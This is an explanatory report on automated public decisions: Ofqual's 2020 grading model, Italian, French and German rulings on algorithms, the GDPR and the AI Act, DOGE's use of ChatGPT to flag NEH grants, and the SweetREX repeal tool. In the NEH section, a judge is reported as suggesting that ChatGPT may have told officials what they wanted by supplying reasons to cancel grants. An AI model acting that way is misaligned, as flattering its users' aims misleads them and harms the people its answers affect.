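Ofqual did not think any model could reliably predict the results of a handful of pupils. It measured the size of a class by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total past entry, an average that stays low if either number is low:

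size = 2 ÷ (1/this year's pupils + 1/past pupils)

When the size was below 5, pupils kept their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone set the share of each grade. In between, Ofqual blended the two. For example, a class of 8 at a school with 24 past pupils counted as size 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30% and the model 70%. The class of ten in the history example would need at least 30 past pupils for the model to apply in full.

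Pupils in small classes gained because they kept their teachers' grades, which were generous. In Latin, 72% of schools had a class small enough for this, and the share of A*s was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction. In biology, the figures were 8% of schools and 0.2 points. Ofqual could have come closer to its national target by lowering grades in larger classes to compensate, but it refused to do this to those pupils.

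The benefit varied by type of school, as the share of A-levels at A or above shows:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020, under the model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

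Small classes probably explain much of the private schools' gain, though these figures do not separate class size from other differences between schools. Private schools and comprehensives both improved by about a tenth relative to their own 2019 results, so the gap between them is less stark than it first appears. The colleges, which often teach large groups, had the stronger complaint because their results barely moved.

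Ofqual reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group. It tested whether the model changed the existing gaps between groups, so a model that carried those gaps forward from earlier years could pass.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 grades from earlier years' data. The model predicted the exact grade for 68% of entries in history, 61% in maths and 27% in Italian, the lowest of any A-level subject. When Ofqual excluded schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual compared these results with ordinary marking, in which two examiners can also give the same script different grades.

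These tests overstated the model's accuracy because they ranked the 2019 pupils by their actual exam marks, whereas in 2020 teachers had to rank pupils without knowing how they would have done in the exams. For subjects like Italian, the tests probably understated its accuracy, because they applied the model even to tiny classes that would have kept their teachers' grades.

The comparison with marking also omits a difference that matters to pupils. An examiner who makes a mistake has at least read the pupil's own answers, and someone else can re-mark them. The 2020 grades were awarded without exams, so there were no answers to read or re-mark.

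In the tests, about four in ten maths pupils got the wrong grade, even though Ofqual had set the model to reproduce the correct national results for each subject. Grades that were too high balanced those that were too low, so the national figures looked right. This met Williamson's target, but a pupil could still lose a university place because of a grade that was too low.

### Four days in August

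A-level results came out on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. It lowered about 25,000 by two or more grades. Even so, the share of grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019.

The appeals system offered little to individual pupils. *The unconscious bias of standardised grades* (Halfon, 2020), published the day before the results, described one route, in which a school could argue that its past results did not represent that year's pupils. Robert Halfon, who chaired the House of Commons education committee, thought this could help schools that were improving. But the school had to make the case, and had to make it about its pupils as a group. Williamson had also promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for such appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.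 Pupils could take the real exam in the autumn, but by then most university courses would have started.

Pupils protested, and some threatened to seek judicial review. On 14 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics, for a review of the models used across the UK. Ofqual had updated its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), which explained the arrangements to schools, on 11 August, but the decision on 17 August to award teachers' grades instead made it out of date within a week. No court ruled on whether Ofqual could lawfully grade pupils partly on their school's record.

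Each pupil then received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). GCSE results were not due until 20 August, so GCSE pupils never had to rely on the model alone. The government gave up both the model and the target, whereas Congress had kept its Medicare formula in law for years while overriding the cuts. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were now A or above. The change also brought back the unfairness between generous and strict schools that Ofqual had built the model to remove.

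### Who was responsible for the model

Ofqual defended itself by saying that it had carried out the government's policy. According to a speech in the House of Commons' *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020), Ofqual told MPs that it had warned the Department for Education on 16 March that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly would be "challenging, if not impossible". It had preferred to hold socially distanced exams. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reported that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, did not think it would have been appropriate to ignore a ministerial direction on the grounds that the public might never trust standardised grades.

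Williamson had told Parliament that Ofqual put in place a system "believed to be fair and robust". He also maintained that he first learned of problems a couple of days after the results. Camden, in *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*, found this hard to believe after hearing Ofqual's evidence about its meetings with ministers. Williamson could still point to the regulator that built the system, even though he had made the most important choice himself, in writing. Butler, who wants ministers to make the main design choices in automated systems personally, might have expected Williamson's choice to settle who was responsible.

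Taylor's argument works well against those who blame Ofqual for the target, although the law required Ofqual only to have regard to government policy, not to obey it. It works less well against the complaint that Ofqual kept too quiet. In July the Education Committee's *Getting the grades they’ve earned* (2020) raised concerns about fairness, and Tes' *MPs warn of 2020 GCSE and A-level grading bias* (2020) reported that the committee had called for immediate publication of the model. Ofqual had explained the general approach by then, but it published the full details only on results day. A month's notice would have given teachers and statisticians time to find cases like the exceptional pupil in a weak school. In November Halfon criticised Ofqual for not raising concerns about a task it had called close to impossible.

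The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (March 2021) found that all four UK nations had used broadly similar methods, so the problems were not unique to Ofqual's formula. But the review did not examine individual pupils' results or judge whether a model was the right policy, the two things that had angered people most. The Office worried that public bodies would now avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash.

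A better model would probably not have prevented this failure. In Ofqual's tests on A-level biology, six of the 11 models predicted the exact grade for 65% to 66% of pupils, although they used quite different statistical methods. To do much better, Ofqual would have needed more evidence about each pupil's own work.

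## Italy, France and Germany: may a machine exercise discretion?

Ofqual dropped its formula before any court could rule on it. In Italy, teachers sued after a ministry used software to send them across the country, and judges had to rule on whether a public body may let an algorithm make a decision alone. They allowed it under certain conditions, and later suggested that algorithms could also have a role in discretionary decisions. France and Germany set different limits, and EU law adds others that apply in all three countries.

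### How Italian teachers ended up far from home

In 2015 Italy began a national plan to give permanent jobs to teachers on its ranked waiting lists. Each teacher ranked all the country's provinces by preference. Those qualified to support disabled pupils also said whether they preferred that work or an ordinary post. The law required the ministry to go through each teacher's provinces in order and, within each province, to try the preferred kind of post first. The ministry used software to do this.

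Phase B of the plan filled existing vacancies, and phase C filled extra posts meant to expand teaching. Judgment no. 2270 of the Consiglio di Stato (2019), Italy's highest administrative court, concerned upper secondary teachers on the Bari lists. The software had placed them in phase B and sent them to distant provinces, to lower secondary schools and subjects they had never taught. Weeks later, in phase C, teachers with lower rankings got jobs in their own provinces and subjects. The better-ranked teachers received no reasons, and they complained that no official had considered their cases.

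The order of the phases may explain part of this, since the extra posts came later. If so, officials working by hand might have produced some of the same results. But the ministry did not explain how the software chose, so nobody outside the ministry could tell a flaw in the plan from an error in the program.

A round of transfers in 2016, also run by an algorithm, led to similar complaints. In September that year the ministry refused a request to see the algorithm, and the challenge went to TAR Lazio, the regional administrative court in Rome, which ruled in 2017 that the source code was an administrative act, open to full access. According to a teachers' union official, whose account Molise Tabloid reported, an expert review found that parts of the code were missing and that the ministry had used two programming languages for different phases. The union was an interested party, and neither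 finding proves that a particular transfer was wrong. The lawsuits went on for years. La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023) published a Bari ruling in favour of another teacher who had challenged the 2016–17 transfers.

### What the Italian judges required

TAR Lazio objected to the automated transfers in *sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (TAR Lazio, 2019), arguing that without stated reasons neither the person affected nor a judge can follow the administration's thinking, which undermines the right to a defence in court. In another ruling that year, it allowed software only a supporting role in a procedure run by an official. ANCI Marche (2026), an association of municipalities, describes that ruling as restrictive.

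The Consiglio di Stato viewed automation much more favorably. In its April 2019 judgment on the Bari teachers, it said that agencies should generally be encouraged to automate repetitive decisions based on objective criteria, even when the program produces the final decision. It reasoned that software works faster and removes the risk of a careless or dishonest official.

But the judges regarded the algorithm as a general administrative rule that people write and a machine applies. The agency must therefore explain it in terms citizens and judges can understand, including who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities they set and which data it uses. A court must be able to review everything from the program's design to the data entered. The rule must also provide an answer for every possible case, however unlikely, because a computer has no discretion to fill gaps.

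The teachers won because nobody could understand how the software had allocated the posts. The judges considered this enough to invalidate the procedure. The results also appeared to break the statutory rule on preferences. By the time of the ruling, the ministry had found the teachers more suitable posts, following an interim order from the same court in 2017.

The 2016 transfers reached the Consiglio di Stato in December 2019. In judgment no. 8472 of the Consiglio di Stato (2019), the ministry argued that its algorithm was simply its instructions put into mathematical form. The judges replied that an agency must prove that its program follows the law. They also rejected commercial confidentiality as an excuse, because a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. They drew three principles from EU law:

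- **Knowability:** people have a right to know that an automated process is making a decision about them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- **Non-exclusivity:** a human being must be able to check the machine's decision and confirm or reject it.
- **Non-discrimination:** the agency must correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects, for example on grounds of ethnic origin, health or political opinion.

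The ministry lost on the issue of the algorithm because of its secrecy. The Bari teachers had also shown specific breaches of the law, but the December claimants did not need to.

Other countries would not necessarily give teachers as much information. *Case 3* (Zußner, 2026) asks lawyers from several legal systems about an imaginary teacher-placement algorithm. Zußner writes that under Austrian law, an administrative court could not make the authority hand over the source code and would have to decide the placement itself, giving its own reasons.

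### How far the judges accepted automated discretion

In April the judges wrote that discretion "certainly cannot be delegated to software" and that officials exercise it when they design the program. But in December they saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. They said discretionary work, especially technical work that depends on expert judgement, could "in the abstract" benefit from algorithms too.

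These statements are compatible if officials use their discretion in advance, by writing criteria, and someone can still reject the result. Primerano (2026), in *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, interprets a February 2020 ruling of the same court this way. Under Australia's 2026 disability law, the chief executive similarly fixes outcomes in advance for listed circumstances.

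The December remark on discretion deserves less weight than the rest of the judgment. The judges described the transfers as an allocation based on objective criteria, so they did not need to decide whether a machine may exercise discretion. They also welcomed programs that go straight to a final decision, but did not reconcile this with the non-exclusivity principle, which requires a person who can overrule the program. They took that principle from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) without discussing the article's exceptions.

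Primerano favours automating discretion in this way because criteria fixed in advance make officials more predictable and easier to hold to account. He concedes that an algorithm can repeat the logic of earlier human choices but cannot depart from them creatively. That is a serious limitation for people with unusual cases. In *British Oxygen*, Lord Reid wanted ministries to hear such people.

Lower courts have since emphasised the human role. Primerano cites a February 2026 ruling in which TAR Lazio held that an agency may not hand a decision over completely to an algorithm, particularly where the decision requires evaluation or discretion. Italian lawyers disagree about whether an agency needs a specific statute before it automates. Primerano thinks the agency's existing powers are usually enough, while others want an explicit legal basis, and a 2025 ruling in Veneto supports them.

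### Italy's 2025 law on AI

Parliament then chose a stricter rule for AI. Article 14 of *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), in force since October 2025, lets public bodies use AI only to support their decisions. The human decision-maker keeps the power to decide and is "the only one responsible" for the result. Public bodies must also ensure that people can find out how the AI works and trace its use.

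This rule applies whether or not a decision involves discretion, so it goes further than the 2019 judgments. But it uses the EU's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output and probably excludes rule-based systems. The teachers' software may have been rule-based, and the 2019 judgments are still the main safeguard for programs of that kind.

The law does not specify how much time or information the official must have, and public bodies must train their staff without extra money. Primerano expects officials to defer to the machine in practice because automated systems carry so much authority. In July 2026 the government sent Parliament a draft decree, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), which would let two national agencies inspect AI systems and impose fines.

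### France: the agency must control and explain the program

In France, legislators set rules before the courts had to. A 2016 law requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm contributes to an individual decision, and to explain the algorithm's rules and main features on request. In 2018 Parliament voted to let agencies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect, to strike this provision down. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations, and that self-learning programs would set the rules.

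The Council upheld the provision in June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that the agency would set in advance the rules and criteria the program used to assess each person. It also relied on several safeguards. The agency must disclose its use of an algorithm and may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Anyone affected can ask the agency to reconsider, and the agency may not rely on the algorithm alone when it responds. If a legally protected secret prevents the agency from explaining the program's main features, it may not base a decision solely on the program.

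The agency must also understand the program and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in plain terms, how the program handled their case. The Council concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the agency controls and approves the revisions.

That ban would stop an agency from using a benefits program that adjusted its own criteria after each batch of claims, but not from training a statistical model on past claims, approving it and then leaving it unchanged. The duty to explain probably excludes more systems. A language model can comply with the ban by staying unchanged for months, but an agency would struggle to explain in detail why the model gave one applicant a particular answer.

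Under the French test, an agency may therefore automate even a discretionary decision if it can write down the criteria and explain how the program applied them.

### Germany: no discretion for the machine

Germany's general rule does depend on discretion. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedures Act, which took effect in 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". A margin of appreciation is leeway to judge whether a legal condition is met, with only limited review by the courts.

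*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) reports few examples of automated decisions in practice, mainly broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. German lawyers also give the older example of traffic lights, whose signals legally count as orders to everyone on the road. The rule lets only legislators choose what to automate, so an agency cannot decide for itself that a task is simple enough.

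The test does not match what computers can do. A law may require officials to refuse a permit if there is a "prevailing public interest" against it. They have no discretion once they find such an interest, and a court can review their finding in full, but deciding what the public interest requires is hard to program. Conversely, an authority may formally have discretion but only one lawful option in a particular case, and some scholars think automation may then be lawful. They consider a case borderline when internal guidelines already fix how officials must use their discretion, which is close to what Italian and French law permit.

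Tax law uses a more flexible test. The tax office may automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A risk-management system flags unusual returns, staff check others at random, and taxpayers can use a special section of the form to request a human review. The general procedure act also requires an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts that people report and the program would miss. A similar duty might have helped the home care recipients in Arkansas whose needs did not fit the algorithm's 23 groups.

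Legislators can also avoid Section 35a more easily than its wording suggests. It is an ordinary statute that gives way to more specific laws, so they can permit automated discretion in a particular field. Several states copied the federal rule, but Bavaria left the ban on automated discretion out of its 2022 digital law. Bavarian authorities must instead check regularly that their algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and offer people advice and hearings offline.

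The biggest gap is that section 35a covers only full automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write that German law has no strong barriers to software that recommends a decision. A system that is not allowed to refuse a permit can therefore still recommend that an official refuse it. They warn that officials may stop using their discretion and just accept the recommendation.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

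EU data protection law narrows that gap. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the last exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed.

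The obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the bank made the decisions.

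The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

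Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a criticism that the ruling could weaken protection. Under the old reading, a court only had to ask whether a person had taken part in the decision. It must now judge how much the score influenced that person, which a claimant may find hard to prove. This is a fair concern about evidence, but the old test was easy to apply mainly because a signature was enough, and that gave organisations an obvious way to avoid the rule.

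The ruling also weakens one of Primerano's arguments. He suggests that a public authority's decision is not, strictly speaking, solely automated, because people play a decisive role in administrative procedure. After SCHUFA, a court would want to know whether people played a decisive role in the particular case before it.

### What the AI Act requires of public bodies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Its bans on certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Most of its duties for public bodies concern "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to decide who gets public benefits, recruit staff or assess students. In *Case 3*, Leonardo Parona, the contributor on EU law, classes the imaginary teacher-placement system as high-risk because it concerns recruitment. That classification would be correct only if the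 program met the Act's definition of AI, which many rule-based systems do not meet.

A public body using a high-risk system must:

- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it
- register its use
- assign people with the training and authority to oversee it
- keep its logs
- tell people when it makes, or helps to make, a decision about them.

The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and disregard its output. A person significantly affected by the resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

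The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2026, the date Primerano gives in an article published at the end of that month. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and recruitment, so public bodies should check the amended text before relying on the August date. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

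### What SCHUFA implies for a "mere" recommendation

In the SCHUFA case, a private company passed a score to a bank. The same reasoning should apply when software advises an official, because the person affected has the same problem. If a program recommends refusing a benefit and the official nearly always agrees without reading the file, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. A risk report from SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, might have met this test if agencies had relied on it heavily enough.

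An authority in that position would need one of the Article 22 exceptions. In Germany, software used by officials with discretion might count as mere support under section 35a but as an automated decision under EU law. The agency would then need a law authorising the automation, which section 35a does not provide.

This resembles *New College London*, in which the UK Supreme Court looked at how often officials rejected the advice. It differs sharply from the American ruling on phone charges, in which formal approval was enough. A high rate of agreement would not be decisive on its own. An agency would have a better defence if it could show that officials had time to read each file, saw evidence besides the recommendation and could reject it without special permission.

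The AI Act covers some recommendations without this inquiry, because its duties apply to high-risk systems that help people decide. But a system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it does only preparatory work or does not materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles individuals. An agency may therefore still have a reason to understate its software's influence.

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act does much to regulate advice on general policy. The GDPR's Article 22 protects people from decisions about them as individuals, and the AI Act's high-risk list does not include recommending a tax rate or a school curriculum for a whole country.

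## ChatGPT and the cancelled US humanities grants

SCHUFA told the EU's highest court that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The US government later made a similar argument about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit, carried out the cancellations. One of its staff had asked ChatGPT whether projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

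Scholarly associations, authors and researchers sued. On 7 May 2026, McMahon, a federal judge in New York, declared the cancellations unlawful on three separate grounds in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

### How the agency was supposed to choose

Congress created the NEH in 1965 and gave its Chair the power to award grants. The President appoints the Chair with the Senate's consent. Before deciding on a grant, the Chair must normally wait for a recommendation from the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the Chair and 26 private citizens with a record in the field. The Chair may reject the recommendation, and may act without one only when the Council takes too long or, under limits the Council sets, when the grant is $30,000 or less.

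In practice, before the Council gives its advice, panels of experts review each proposal and the agency's staff then make their own recommendation. Chairs have accepted the Council's advice more than 90% of the time. Several people have read and judged each proposal by then, so the high acceptance rate does not suggest a lack of scrutiny.

The statute contains much less about taking a grant back. If a project substantially fails to serve its purpose, the Chair can count that against the recipient's later applications, stop the recipient from using the agency's name, or require a disclaimer. A federal regulation also lets an agency end grants that no longer serve the agency's priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the NEH for about two decades, could remember only a couple of terminations. The ones he could describe involved recipients who had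 broken the terms of their grants.

### One vague question

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants awarded since Joe Biden became president in 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in the grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable.

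Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model had to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

The words "at all" set a very low bar, and a yes-or-no answer could not show how weak a connection was. Three of the results show the effect:

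- One project studied how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT answered yes. Its explanation summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI".
- Another would have restored the oldest surviving Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York. ChatGPT answered yes because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture.
- A third planned discussions about Chinese American veterans. ChatGPT answered yes because the project would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature, explaining that this one "focuses on veterans".

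McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone could explain most of these answers, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no.

Fox copied the answers into the lists that DOGE used to select grants for cancellation. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting Chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose "DEI Rationale" showed no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. Fox sent the termination letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The standard letter cited the President's agenda and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

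ChatGPT's role counts as classification on the five-step scale, but answering yes, that a grant related to DEI, came close to deciding to cancel it. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

### DOGE had no power to cancel the grants

The court held that DOGE had acted beyond its legal authority (ultra vires). Congress gave the NEH's funding power to its Chair, and no statute gives DOGE any authority over the agency's grants. An executive order cannot create such authority. The government had itself told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory".

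The government maintained that McDonald had made the decision, and he testified that he was "the final decider". But he wrote the opposite in an email to Fox, and he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf".

This is compatible with the Supreme Court's ruling on phone charges, because the FCC could have rejected the company's figures. By contrast, when McDonald objected to some of the cancellations, his supposed advisers overruled him.

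### Free speech

The First Amendment lets the government choose its own message, and Congress may decline to pay for an activity. But when the government funds private people to express their own ideas, it may not take the money away because it dislikes their viewpoint. The court treated NEH grants as funding for private expression. Recipients can copyright their work, and under the agency's own terms, the work does not necessarily represent the agency's views.

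McMahon found two violations. DOGE had cancelled some grants because it associated them with DEI, and others because it associated them with the Biden administration. Many of the DEI labels were plainly wrong, but that was no defence, because officials had acted on what they thought the projects expressed.

The government replied that it need not subsidise every kind of speech. The judge accepted the principle, but said the cases supporting it concerned funding limits that Congress had enacted. For the NEH, Congress had done nearly the opposite, telling the agency to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities and to give particular regard to scholars from underrepresented groups. A new administration may still set lawful priorities for future grants.

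### Equal protection

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from treating people unequally because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. If the government classifies people by race, it must show a compelling reason and a close fit between that reason and the classification.

The court found such classifications in Fox's keyword searches and in hundreds of ChatGPT's explanations. One grant would have paid for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War. ChatGPT labelled it DEI because the event had significantly affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed, saying the film was "focused on a singular race."

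The government argued that it had not classified grants by protected characteristics and so needed only a rational basis for cancelling them, such as rewarding merit or cutting waste. McMahon held that the cancellations failed even that lenient test, because a project's focus on Black or Jewish history is not evidence that it lacks merit or wastes money.

This ground may be the most open to challenge. DOGE sorted projects by the people they studied, but equal protection cases usually concern the race or sex of the people the government treats differently. Under DOGE's method, a white historian of slavery could have lost a grant while a Black scholar of Victorian poetry kept one. The opinion treats sorting by subject as a racial classification without closely examining this difference.

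### Whose classifications were they?

The government also argued that any discrimination in the labels came from ChatGPT. It said Fox had used the model only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and decided what to look for. Fox had then pasted the explanations word for word into his lists and had defended several of them under oath. There was no evidence that he or Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked them. She compared the government to lawyers who file briefs with AI-invented citations and cannot avoid punishment by blaming the software. She concluded that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of its official actions, they are its own for constitutional purposes.

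Under this rule, the government is responsible because it adopted the output, regardless of how much thought an official gave it. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, Australia's tax office was not bound by a computer-generated letter because no official had reached the conclusion it expressed.

The rule is easiest to apply when a model's output includes a written explanation. If Fox had used a program that returned only a score, he would have had no sentence about Black civil rights to adopt, and the plaintiffs might have needed other proof that he meant to discriminate. A language model's explanation is an unreliable guide to what produced its answer, but that mattered little here because Fox had presented the explanations as the reasons for cancelling grants.

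### Prompts as evidence of motive

Officials seldom write down an unlawful reason for each of a thousand decisions, but Fox's prompt recorded the test he was applying, and ChatGPT's answers gave a reason for each grant. McMahon read the prompt as an "ideological filter" whose only purpose was to find viewpoints the government wanted to suppress. The two veterans' projects were also useful evidence because the clearest difference between them was the veterans' ethnicity.

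The court might easily never have seen any of this. The government first presented 27 documents as the full record of the decision, and none of them showed that ChatGPT had been used. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, has since published a list of the exhibits, which include the spreadsheets, emails and testimony.

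Some evidence may be permanently lost because officials used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically. The judge criticised this but imposed no penalty. The plaintiffs had won without the messages, and they had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit.

### What depended on the AI

| Ground | Evidence that did not involve ChatGPT | What ChatGPT added |
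|---|---|---|
| No statutory power | DOGE overruled the acting Chair and sent the letters | Very little |
| Free speech | The agency's DEI ratings, a list titled "Biden Grants", DOGE's public statements | The prompt, and a written DEI reason for many grants |
| Equal protection | Keyword searches for terms such as "tribal" and "gay" | Hundreds of reasons that referred to race, religion or sex |

The cancellations would probably still have been unlawful on all three grounds even if Fox had read every description himself and reached the same answers. McMahon had temporarily blocked them in 2025, before the evidence about ChatGPT emerged, because they probably violated free speech. The plaintiffs had not yet persuaded her that DOGE lacked the power to act. Later evidence about who had controlled the decisions changed her mind, and most of it did not concern AI.

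ChatGPT may not have changed many outcomes either. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 had been labelled as DEI, some by NEH staff and others by ChatGPT. DOGE also cancelled several hundred unlabelled grants because they dated from the Biden years, and spared only about 40 from that period. A project that ChatGPT judged unrelated to DEI therefore had little protection. ChatGPT mainly supplied quick reasons for cancellations that DOGE was likely to make anyway.

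The ruling leaves open whether careless use of a language model is unlawful in itself. US courts normally deal with poor reasoning by agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets them overturn "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. The plaintiffs made such a claim, but McMahon did not decide it. Supreme Court orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. If an agency head with clear legal power to end grants used an equally vague prompt to look for breaches of the grants' terms, none of the three grounds would obviously apply, and a court would have to decide whether the method was too careless to be lawful.

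### The order and the appeal

The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. The order also covers recipients who had not sued. It does not require immediate payment, because claims for money owed under a federal contract generally belong in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims.

The case is now before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page from a progressive legal organisation, describes the court as still considering the equal protection question. The plaintiffs filed a separate appeal over an earlier ruling in August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

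Developments in other cases are mixed. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a dispute over cancelled research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The refusal sets no precedent. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reported that the same month, judges on the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, questioned whether cuts to an Illinois non-profit's education grants were viewpoint discrimination at all.

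The Second Circuit could overturn the ruling on jurisdictional grounds, without considering whether ChatGPT's classifications were the government's own. The government argued before McMahon that the whole case was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. It has also put a jurisdictional argument at the centre of its appeal over Harvard's federal funding, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026).

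## Language models that draft and delete US regulations

In 2025 DOGE also promoted a language model for choosing which federal regulations to repeal and drafting the repeals. Each NEH cancellation affected one grant recipient, whereas a regulation binds everyone it covers. An agency that wants to repeal a regulation must usually go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, just as it did to make the regulation, and must be able to defend its reasons in court. The US Department of Transportation has since planned to draft new rules with Gemini, Google's language model, and Virginia has used AI to look for cuts in its regulations.

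### SweetREX: from a yes or no to a draft repeal

DOGE's tool became known as SweetREX after its developer, Christopher Sweet, an undergraduate on leave from the University of Chicago, according to a Wired report quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. It ran mainly on Gemini, and DOGE had used it to review more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, later obtained DOGE's presentation to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the instructions for reviewers, as FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reported.

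The reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describes a spreadsheet in which each row is one section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of regulations in force. A row goes through these steps:

1. The model receives the section and the text of the statutes that the Code cites as authority for it. It answers YES or NO to whether a statute requires the section, and gives a reason.
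2. A member of the agency's policy staff selects AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. The last option is for special cases, such as a section the agency is already repealing separately.
3. If the section is staying, the reviewer looks at any clauses the model has marked for deletion, and can rescue them or add others. In a sample row about sugar processors who sell more than their quota, one marked clause sets the penalty at three times the sugar's market value.
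4. The reviewer recommends a procedure. A controversial repeal should start with a proposed rule and public comments. A routine one can be a "direct final rule", which takes effect without a separate proposal unless it attracts serious objections.
5. Lawyers upload the spreadsheet. The software returns a marked-up copy of the regulation and drafts of both kinds of rule, including the preamble, which is the published explanation of what the agency is doing and why. The lawyers edit these and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews rules.

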